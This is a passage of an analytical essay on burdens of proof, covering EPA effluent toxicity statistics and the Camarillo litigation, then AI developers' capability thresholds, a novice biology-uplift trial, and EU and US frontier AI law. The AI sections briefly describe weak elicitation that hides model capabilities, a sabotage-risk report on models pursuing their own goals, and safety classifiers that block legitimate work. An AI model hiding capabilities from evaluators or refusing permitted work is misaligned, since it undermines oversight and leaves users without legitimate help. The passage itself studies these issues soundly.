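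This defence matters because plants test repeatedly. If the false alarm rate is 5%, a plant with harmless effluent that tests every month has a 46% chance of failing at least one test in a year. Even at a 1.3% rate, the chance is about 15%. EPA had warned against seeking a civil penalty on the basis of a single test.

### The Test of Significant Toxicity

EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) makes much the same criticism of the traditional analysis that Schuirmann made of the power approach for generic drugs: it can penalise precise data and reward noisy data. EPA's alternative keeps the animals and the laboratory work but changes the statistics:

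1. The analyst takes the results for the control and for the effluent at its permitted concentration in the river.
2. The null hypothesis is that the effluent mean is no more than a fraction b of the control mean. EPA set b at 0.75 for chronic tests, so a reduction of 25% or more is unacceptable. For acute tests b is 0.80, a stricter limit because the effect is death.
3. The analyst calculates how far the effluent mean lies above that fraction, in standard errors:

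   t = (effluent mean − b × control mean) / √(s₁²/n₁ + b² × s₂²/n₂)

s₁ and n₁ are the standard deviation and number of replicates for the effluent, and s₂ and n₂ are those for the control. The effluent passes if t is above a critical value that depends on alpha, and otherwise counts as toxic.

Alpha is now the consumer's risk at the limit, the chance that an effluent with exactly a 25% effect in a chronic test will pass. EPA recommended a different alpha for each kind of test.

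| Test | b | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic: fish and green algae | 0.75 | 25% |
| Chronic: water flea | 0.75 | 20% |
| Chronic: mysid shrimp | 0.75 | 15% |
| Chronic: sea urchin fertilisation, shellfish larvae, giant kelp | 0.75 | 5% |
| Acute: survival of fish, water fleas and mysid shrimp | 0.80 | 10% |

EPA chose these values using more than 2,000 real tests and over a million computer simulations. It wanted an effluent with an unacceptable effect to fail at least 75% of the time, and one with an effect of 10% or less to fail no more than 5% of the time. (The document says the second kind should be declared "non-toxic" no more than 5% of the time, which must be a slip.) The second aim limits the producer's risk, and it explains why alpha varies. Where the animals' results naturally vary more, a strict alpha would fail too many harmless effluents, so EPA accepted a higher consumer's risk.

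### One effluent at two laboratories

Suppose the control animals in a water flea test have 30 young on average and those in the effluent have 26, a reduction of 13%. Each group has ten replicates, and a careful laboratory gets a standard deviation of 5 in both. For the traditional test at the 5% level,

(30 − 26) / √(5²/10 + 5²/10) = 4 / 2.24 = 1.79

This exceeds the critical value of 1.73, so the effluent counts as toxic. For the new test,

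(26 − 0.75 × 30) / √(5²/10 + 0.75² × 5²/10) = 3.5 / 1.98 = 1.77

The critical value at an alpha of 20% is about 0.86, so the effluent passes easily.

If an erratic laboratory gets the same averages with a standard deviation of 12, the two results fall to 0.75 and 0.74. The traditional test no longer finds a significant difference, and the new test no longer rules out an effect of 25%.

| Standard deviation | Traditional test: toxic if the effluent mean is below | Verdict at 26 | New test: passes if the effluent mean is above | Verdict at 26 |
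|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.1 | toxic | 24.2 | passes |
| 12 | 20.7 | passes | 26.6 | toxic |

The traditional figures assume a direct comparison of two groups. The usual procedures for five concentrations require a somewhat larger difference, to allow for the extra comparisons.

Reversing the burden explains only the change at the erratic laboratory, where the effluent now fails because the discharger loses when the data are unclear. At the careful laboratory, the effluent passes because the new test tolerates effects below 25%, and it would also pass if the authority had to prove that the effect exceeded 25%. With standard deviations between about 5.2 and 10.2, the effluent passes both the old and new tests.

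EPA advises permitting authorities to choose one approach in advance and use it consistently, which stops either side from picking the test that suits it after seeing the data.

The next table shows how often each test would flag various effluents, assuming the same two laboratories, ten replicates and known variability.

| True reduction in young | Careful laboratory, traditional | Careful laboratory, new | Erratic laboratory, traditional | Erratic laboratory, new |
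|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 0.2% | 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 38% | 8% | 14% | 46% |
| 25% | 96% | 80% | 40% | 80% |

Under the traditional test, a plant with harmful effluent benefits from hiring the erratic laboratory, which would miss a 25% effect 60% of the time, compared with 4% for the careful one. Under the new test, the erratic laboratory is a bad choice for a plant with clean effluent, and it cannot raise the chance of passing above 20% for any effluent with an effect of 25% or more.

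Adding replicates also has opposite effects under the two tests. If the careful laboratory uses 20 replicates instead of 10, an effluent with a 10% effect fails the traditional test 60% of the time instead of 38%, but fails the new one only about 1% of the time instead of 8%. The discharger of such an effluent therefore benefits from paying for better data only under the new test. EPA stresses that the discharger has to decide on extra replicates before the test starts, so it can't add them after a bad result.

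As with generic drugs, better data help less near the limit. An effluent with a 20% effect is acceptable under EPA's definition, but at the careful laboratory it would fail the new test about 53% of the time with 10 replicates and 41% with 20.

### What the simulations leave out

Fox, Diamond and colleagues compared the two approaches by calculation and resampling in *Comparison of Statistical Approaches Applied to the Ceriodaphnia dubia Chronic*, and summarised how much results vary within tests at Californian laboratories. They too found that the chance of a toxic verdict depends on that variability and on the number of replicates. A discharger therefore needs to know how consistent its laboratory's results are before it can tell whether the new test helps or harms it.

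EPA also applied both tests to existing data. According to the California Court of Appeal's *Camarillo Sanitary District v. State Water Resources Control Board* (2025), EPA reported that the new test flagged fewer samples with average effects of 10% to 15% than the traditional test did, and that it flagged every sample with an average effect above 25%, some of which the traditional test missed. The new test's design guarantees the second result, because if the measured effluent mean is below 75% of the control mean, t is negative and the effluent cannot pass, whatever the quality of the data.

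The dischargers' strongest evidence is still Moore's set of clean samples. Simulations based on the variation between replicates will miss a fault that affects a whole group of animals, such as a problem with the sample's container, and extra replicates from the same container would not fix this. If the six laboratories that found toxicity in clean water had measured small differences, the new test would have cleared many of those samples, but it would have failed them all if the measured reductions had been more than 25%.

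### Presumed toxic

Dischargers complained of a presumption of guilt even before the null was reversed. In *Edison Electric*, they argued that a finding of toxicity would create an irrebuttable presumption against them and so violate their right to due process. Randolph replied that the lawsuit was their chance to rebut the method, and that they could still contest individual results.

The complaint fits the new test better. In 2021, a federal appeals court wrote that the test "presumes that a sample is toxic absent statistically significant evidence to the contrary", a passage that the California Court of Appeal quotes.

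Regulators reply that someone has to bear the risk of unclear data, and that the old methods set no limit on how often toxic effluent would pass. A discharger can also reduce its risk by paying for more replicates or a better laboratory, which the public cannot do. EPA says more precise testing improves a permittee's ability "to prove the negative that a sample is acceptable".

EPA also softened the change by lowering the standard of proof when it moved the burden. If nothing else is known about the plant, a water flea result at the cut-off means about an 80% probability that the effect is below 25%. By Kaplan's formula, an authority that requires 80% probability treats passing an unacceptable effluent as four times as bad as failing an acceptable one. At 95%, it would treat it as nineteen times as bad.

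The rest of the complaint concerns what the authority has to prove in court. The authority still carries the burden of persuasion, but if the permit defines a violation as a failed test, proof of the failure is enough. Given only the erratic laboratory's result in the example, the chance that the effluent's true effect is 25% or more is just under one in four, so the authority would lose if it had to prove unacceptable toxicity by a preponderance of the evidence. It wins because it only has to prove that the plant failed the test, which nobody disputes.

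The regulators' answer is persuasive when a large plant chose a bad laboratory to save money, but weaker when the variation comes from the test animals or when a small town cannot afford many replicates.

### California's policy and the *Camarillo* case

California's State Water Resources Control Board began revising its toxicity rules in 2003 and proposed using the new test in 2011. According to its *Statewide Aquatic Toxicity Provisions*, the board adopted the policy in December 2020 and confirmed it in October 2021, and EPA approved it in May 2023. The policy requires laboratories to report the percentage effect as well as a pass or fail result. It also imposes toxicity limits on sewage works that discharge at least 5 million gallons a day and are required to have a programme for treating industrial waste before it reaches them. Officials need not first find that these plants have a reasonable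 potential for toxic discharges.

California's sewage agencies had objected for years. Their association, CASA (2018), called numerical limits for chronic toxicity "unnecessary and inappropriate" and argued that they would not improve environmental outcomes. When the board adopted the policy, CASA still had concerns about the mandatory use of the new test, according to its *State Water Board Adopts Toxicity Provisions*.

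The Camarillo Sanitary District and two associations of dischargers sued. In August 2025 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the state could not use the test to decide compliance with federal discharge permits, but upheld the rest of the policy under state law. Federal regulations list two approved measures of chronic toxicity for freshwater organisms, the NOEC and the IC25, and the court held that the new test produces neither. This reason had little to do with the burden of proof.

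The board argued that the regulations cover how laboratories generate data, not how analysts interpret them. The court answered that toxicity has no meaning apart from the method used to measure it, so a change in the statistics can change what counts as toxic. The traditional test is designed to detect any observable effect, while the new one allows effects of up to 25%. If b were only a statistical choice, the court reasoned, the state could just as well allow a 99% reduction. The court also refused to defer to EPA or the board, because it considered the regulations unambiguous and saw no finding that the two tests were equivalent.

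The dischargers therefore won partly because the new test is more lenient than the old one towards small effects. The court reproduced an EPA comparison of samples with average effects between 10% and 15%. The old test classified 98% of them as toxic, and the new test classified none as toxic. A plant with such effluent and a competent laboratory would be better off under the new test, which the court struck down. The judges accepted that the new test was probably more accurate and fairer to dischargers at risk of false positives, but held that EPA would have to approve it by regulation.

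Under the ruling, California could still use the IC25, which is based on the same 25% effect. If officials compare that estimate with the permitted concentration without a margin for error, an effluent at the limit passes about half the time, compared with 20% of the time for water fleas under the new test. The effluent in the example, with a 13% reduction, would probably pass at both laboratories.

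Another panel of the state's Court of Appeal had reached the opposite conclusion about the test in an unpublished decision in December 2024. The California Supreme Court agreed to hear the case on 12 November 2025, according to GMSR's *Camarillo Sanitary Dist. v. State Water Resources Control Bd* (2025). Ettinger (2025), in *Supreme Court will decide water quality case*, expected the court to consider only the test, not the rest of the policy. Meanwhile, California Water Boards' *Groundwater Addendum 2* revised a draft permit in response to the Court of Appeal's ruling.

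The case was still undecided on 17 July 2026, when the California Supreme Court (2026) listed its two questions. The first is whether the state's adoption of the test violates the federal regulations, and the second is whether the court should defer to EPA's and the board's readings of those regulations. Neither question is whether a regulator may presume that a permit holder's effluent is toxic.

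## AI developers' capability thresholds: what counts as ruling out a danger

The companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that have published frameworks for managing such risks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards or restrictions are due. The developer normally sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the outcome. The consumer's risk is the chance that the developer releases a dangerous model without enough protection, and the producer's risk is the chance that it restricts a harmless one.

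When a test is too weak either to show that a model has a dangerous ability or to rule it out, the developer needs a default assumption. As with the null hypothesis for generic drugs, the default determines who gains from poor data.

### Two defaults

From May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the AI company to presume danger. For each new model, unless Anthropic could make a case that the model was far enough below every threshold, it had to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

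A model past that threshold needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If Anthropic could not provide these safeguards immediately, it had to find equally protective interim measures or withdraw the model. It also had to pause training equally capable models until its security was ready.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite default at Google DeepMind, which introduces protections against misuse only if its tests identify a dangerous capability. Read literally, this policy leaves a model without those protections when a test is inconclusive. The company can prepare protections early by forecasting when a model will reach a threshold, but the forecast alone does not put them in place.

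Anthropic acted on its default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but could not rule out that it did, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. Anthropic added in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it might remove the safeguards if later work showed that the model was below the threshold.

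Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next safety level, ASL-4. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objects that the company promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The objection is only partly right, because Anthropic had defined a capability that it expected to require ASL-4, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and it could test for that. But it had not published the safeguards it would use if a model had that capability.

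OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore restricted its own staff before it had concluded that the model was Critical, because the evidence did not rule that out.

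"Cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning unless the developer says how sure it needs to be, since the phrase fits both a 1% and a 40% chance of danger. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against established practice in risk management, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

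### A trial with 153 novices

A model can do well on written biology questions and still be little help at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in what they call the largest randomised trial of its kind (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

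The main outcome was finishing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the study, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

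The published interval includes both 1, which means no help, and 2, which means a doubling. Suppose a framework requires safeguards if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success. If the uncertainty is about symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies roughly a 13% probability that the true figure is above 2.

| Claim | Probability | Proved by a preponderance? | Proved at 95%? |
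|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps at least a little | 85.5% | yes | no |
| AI at least doubles success | about 13% | no | no |
| AI less than doubles success | about 87% | yes | no |

At a 95% standard, the side with the burden of proof loses, because a critic cannot prove that the models double a novice's chances and a developer cannot rule it out. At a 50% standard, the developer wins regardless of who has the burden, because the models probably do not double those chances. By Kaplan's formula, a 13% probability of a doubling justifies safeguards if leaving a dangerous model without them is at least seven times as bad as putting them on a harmless one. That condition seems easy to meet for biological weapons and a safeguard with fairly minor drawbacks.

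Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, so its null hypothesis was that AI does not help. They expected about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial was therefore likely to find "no significant difference" even if AI had doubled those odds.

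A trial to rule out a doubling would have to be much larger. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people finished either way, researchers would need roughly 730 participants for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling at the 5% level. Anthropic (2026), which supported the trial, says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. The delay hurts a developer that has to prove safety more than a critic who has to prove danger. If an old model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor probably does too, but an old model's failure to help is only weak evidence that its successor will also fail.

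### Which result to count

Hong and colleagues chose their main outcome measure before the trial began. Someone who could choose it afterwards might have reported a different conclusion from the same laboratory work.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Benefit from AI at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | no |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | narrowly not (p = 0.059) |
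| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | yes (p = 0.025) |

The third row is weak evidence by itself, because with four tasks after the initial pipetting exercise and two ways of counting participants, at least one significant result was more likely to occur by chance. Progress through the tasks is stronger evidence, because the group with AI had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. However, the steps are not independent, since nobody can finish a late step without finishing the earlier ones.

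Whether partial progress matters depends on which danger is being ruled out. Someone who completes most of the steps to make a virus still has no virus, so a threshold based on completed weapons should ignore partial progress. But the trial stopped after eight weeks, and a determined person could keep going. For a developer that has to rule out danger, faster progress is therefore a reason to doubt that a low completion rate would stay low.

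The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the choice of test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), one threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that overall AI progress doubles in speed or that researchers become twice as productive. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. If a model helps researchers write code twice as fast but they still wait as long for computers to run their experiments, overall progress less than doubles in speed. The model could then cross the threshold if it refers to researchers' productivity, but not if it refers to overall progress.

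### Abilities that the testers miss

Developers can only measure the capabilities their staff manage to draw out of a model, a process researchers call elicitation. When elicitation is weak, testers underestimate what the model can do. Suppose a model answers each difficult laboratory question correctly one time in five. A tester who asks each question once will record a score of about 20%. A user who asks a question ten times and can recognise the right answer will get it 89% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

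A confidence interval covers only chance variation under the conditions of the test, so it leaves out the error caused by weak prompting. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, and a model scores 30% with simple prompts but would score 55% with expert ones. The 95% interval around the measured score runs from about 21% to 39% on 100 tasks, and from about 27% to 33% on 1,000 tasks. Both intervals are below the threshold, so the developer would wrongly conclude that the model can't reach it, and would be more confident of this after the larger test.

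Clumsy prompting also tends to make a model look less capable than it is, and seldom more. If the testers turn out to have done a poor job, a finding that the model is dangerous usually still holds, but a finding that it is safe may not. A developer can therefore put the burden of persuasion on itself, demand 95% confidence and still clear dangerous models far more than 5% of the time, because its tests understate what the models can do.

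Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to test models without the safety training that might hide an ability, and to allow for the tools, extra training and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. They also had to leave some headroom for later improvements. This headroom works like a guard band, but nobody knows how wide to make it. Anthropic's first policy had called for a sixfold margin in model scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

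Shah and colleagues note that an attacker may put much more effort into defeating safeguards than the developer's testers do. They suggest that developers compensate by giving testers advantages an attacker would lack, such as full knowledge of the defences.

The novices in the laboratory trial may also have got less from the models than they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. But those who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and the novices may not have known enough to notice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

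Their trial also points to the opposite error, overestimating danger. Developers often rely on written tests, on which the models had beaten experts, yet the models gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work. A written test can therefore exaggerate the danger posed by a novice, while weak elicitation hides the danger posed by someone more skilled.

### Whether to act on doubt

A precautionary trigger makes most sense when a mistake could be catastrophic and the safeguard imposes little burden. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call for thresholds with margins of safety and for developers to "err on the side of safety" when data are scarce.

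The developer controls the evidence, which is another reason to make it rule the danger out. As with generic drugs, a company that has to do this has a reason to pay for good tests. The incentive is weaker for AI, because a test that doesn't try hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities can look like good evidence of safety. A precautionary rule therefore needs independent checks on how hard the testers tried.

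Anthropic also gained practice from acting early. It wanted to find faults in its ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure it needed them. It later reported that the safeguards had been feasible at reasonable cost.

False alarms still harm people who have done nothing wrong. The main safeguard against misuse of Opus 4 is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. Anthropic accepted that they would sometimes block legitimate work and moderately increase computing costs. It offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted, but a student or a small laboratory may find it hard to qualify.

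Pausing development requires a larger expected benefit than adding classifiers does. Suppose a pause costs a developer and its users 100 times as much as classifiers. At a 13% probability of danger, classifiers are worthwhile if they prevent harm at least about seven times their cost, but a pause would have to prevent harm about 700 times the cost of classifiers. "Cannot rule out" may therefore justify filtering answers about viruses without justifying a halt to training, so a framework with a single trigger for both will get one of them wrong.

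Precautionary triggers may also stop distinguishing between models. Anthropic says that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, a situation the company calls a "zone of ambiguity". If every new model falls into this zone, every new model will trigger the safeguards, and the developer might as well require them for all advanced models and use the tests only to decide when stronger safeguards are needed.

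### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Its policy required a written case about the danger of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own only for models that crossed the threshold. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, which contained much of what the policy would have required if Anthropic had been unable to rule out the capability.

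Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Explaining the change, it wrote that its doubts about whether models had passed a threshold gave it a weak case for urging other companies and governments to act. It also expected that it could not meet some higher safety levels alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a report by the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible".

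Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that every developer past a capability threshold make a strong argument that its models will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. This keeps the burden of persuasion on developers, but only as a recommendation. Anthropic itself promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the weapons threat from people with basic training, and to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

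| Framework | If the evidence neither shows danger nor rules it out |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | treat the model as past the threshold, and restrict it if the safeguards are not ready |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | keep existing protections, publish the evidence and let company leaders weigh risks against benefits |
| Google DeepMind, April 2025 | add no protections against misuse until tests identify the capability |
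| OpenAI in practice, 2026 | treat the model as High as a precaution, or tighten internal controls if Critical cannot be ruled out |

In legal terms, the new policy turns much of the company's burden of persuasion into a burden of production. The company must disclose its evidence and reasoning, but it is no longer automatically required to restrict a model when its argument leaves doubt. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead.

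Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the speed of AI progress. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will wait until its protection matches theirs. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to.

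Anthropic's defence is that if one careful developer stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A footnote in its earlier policy had already said that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The argument can be true, but every developer in a close race can make it, and Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. As a partial check, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any Risk Report in which this comparison plays a major role. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that could double the speed of AI progress and the public version omits important information.

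In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A developer may have good scientific reasons to move a threshold, but when it also runs the tests, outsiders need to see the old and new thresholds to know whether a model was cleared because of better evidence or because the threshold changed.

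## AI law: prohibition to be enforced or permission to be earned

Developers can rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic did, but not a statute. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the most advanced AI models. None requires a developer to persuade an official that a model is safe before releasing it. Under all four, developers must produce evidence, and the authority must generally prove a violation before imposing a penalty.

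Who bears the risk of doubt under each law depends on who must produce evidence, who must persuade, to what standard, and what happens if doubt remains. These rules can differ from one decision to another under the same law, as they do in Europe.

### Europe's presumption about large models

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must assess and reduce those risks. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters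 would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the provider may add "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds that the arguments are too weak and that the provider "was not able to demonstrate" this, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

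The provider therefore carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* both read the Commission's guidelines this way. The standard of proof is less clear. A provider that showed its model was 60% likely to be harmless would win under a preponderance standard, but the word "exceptionally" suggests that the Commission may ask for more. It is also unclear what the provider has to disprove. Orrick describes rebutting the presumed capabilities, whereas the wording of Article 52 seems to let a provider concede them and argue that the model is still not a risk.

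Below the line, the Commission has to act first. It may designate a model as posing systemic risk using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons", so this route doesn't help a provider that thinks the Commission misjudged the original evidence.

These procedures partly compensate for computing power being a weak measure of danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that researchers treat it as an "initial filter" because more computation tends to make models more capable and because hardware is relatively easy to monitor. But a wasteful developer can exceed the threshold with a harmless model, and an efficient one can build a dangerous model below it. The provider has to correct the first kind of error and the Commission the second. Nobody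 has found a natural threshold either. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would start regulating at points from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and California's law starts at 10^26.

The EU presumption puts the burden on the AI provider, as a permission regime would, but it only determines which rules apply. A provider that fails to persuade the Commission may still release its model, with extra duties, whereas a drug company that fails to persuade the FDA may not sell its drug.

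### What the Commission must show

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it prefers to start with technical discussions with providers and to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

Officials can test a model without first showing that anyone broke a rule. *Article 92* allows an evaluation when other information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. Under procedural rules adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand source code, model weights and any other access that the provider's employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

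*Article 93* allows the Commission to require safeguards if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A concern can meet this test even when the danger is improbable, so a 10% chance of catastrophe might be enough. By Kaplan's formula, a 10% threshold implies that failing to act on a real danger is nine times as bad as imposing needless safeguards. Oddly, the condition is vaguest for the most drastic measures. The Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", with no stated standard of evidence.

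In urgent cases the Commission can block a model from the market before it opens formal proceedings. The July rules require a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" that the provider broke the Act. A prima facie case is one that would succeed if nobody answered it, so this second requirement is close to a burden of production. Blocking a model this way resembles suspending a pesticide while the cancellation case continues.

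Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, when it "finds that the provider intentionally or negligently" broke the rules. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The article doesn't specify the burden or standard of proof. In competition cases, where the Commission imposes similar fines, EU courts require it to prove the infringement and give the company the benefit of the doubt. They would probably do the same here.

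Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code. Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory goes ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. It must define "acceptable" beforehand and include a safety margin to allow for the limits of its tests.

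Inside the company, this works as a permission rule, since staff should not release the model unless they can show that the risk is acceptable. But the company writes the criteria and judges the result. If the Commission disagrees, it has to show that the company failed in its duties.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three require developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and to report serious incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

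In Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. A developer worried about penalties therefore has a reason to write a vague framework. If a company promises to withhold any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a virus, and then releases such a model, the attorney general has a definite promise to enforce. If the company promised only to "take account of" biological risks, there may be no breach to prove.

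The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. A developer may not make materially misleading claims about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes an exception for good faith. A company that honestly but wrongly tells the public its model is safe may therefore escape a penalty for saying so, and the public bears the consequences of the mistake.

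Incident-reporting rules count doubt against the developer. In Illinois, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that it has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for proof. New York also allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, an Illinois developer has only 24 hours. Large developers in Illinois must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

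Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe, so a company could pass by carefully following a weak framework.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the Illinois law. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. A citizens' group could sue over smoke violations at the Hayden power station that the state had largely ignored, but private groups in Illinois and New York can't sue an AI company for breaking its promises.

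The law firms do not mention any special burden or standard of proof in the state laws. Under the ordinary American rule, the attorney general would have to prove a violation by a preponderance of the evidence.

| Decision | Must produce evidence | Must persuade | Standard | If doubt remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: remove a model above 10^25 operations from the systemic-risk category | provider | provider | "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | extra duties apply |
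| EU: require safeguards after an evaluation | Commission, with access from the provider | Commission | "serious and substantiated concern" | the concern itself may be enough |
| EU: block a model urgently | Commission | Commission | "prima facie finding" of a breach, plus urgency | model stays on sale unless the prima facie case is made |
| EU: fine a provider | Commission | probably the Commission | not stated | probably no fine |
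| States: penalise a developer | attorney general, using the developer's reports | attorney general | probably preponderance | no penalty |

### Proposals to make developers prove safety

Many researchers want developers to prove more before going ahead. They usually propose a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Scholefield and colleagues quote a definition in which the developer identifies the hazards, works out how they could cause harm, evaluates its safeguards and shows that the remaining risk is below a maximum "set by the regulator". This maximum corresponds to the margin in an equivalence test.

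Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that developers should give "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how its model reaches conclusions. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can do this yet and accept broader risk assessments in the meantime. Raman and colleagues also recommend affirmative safety as a way to get companies to respect risk thresholds.

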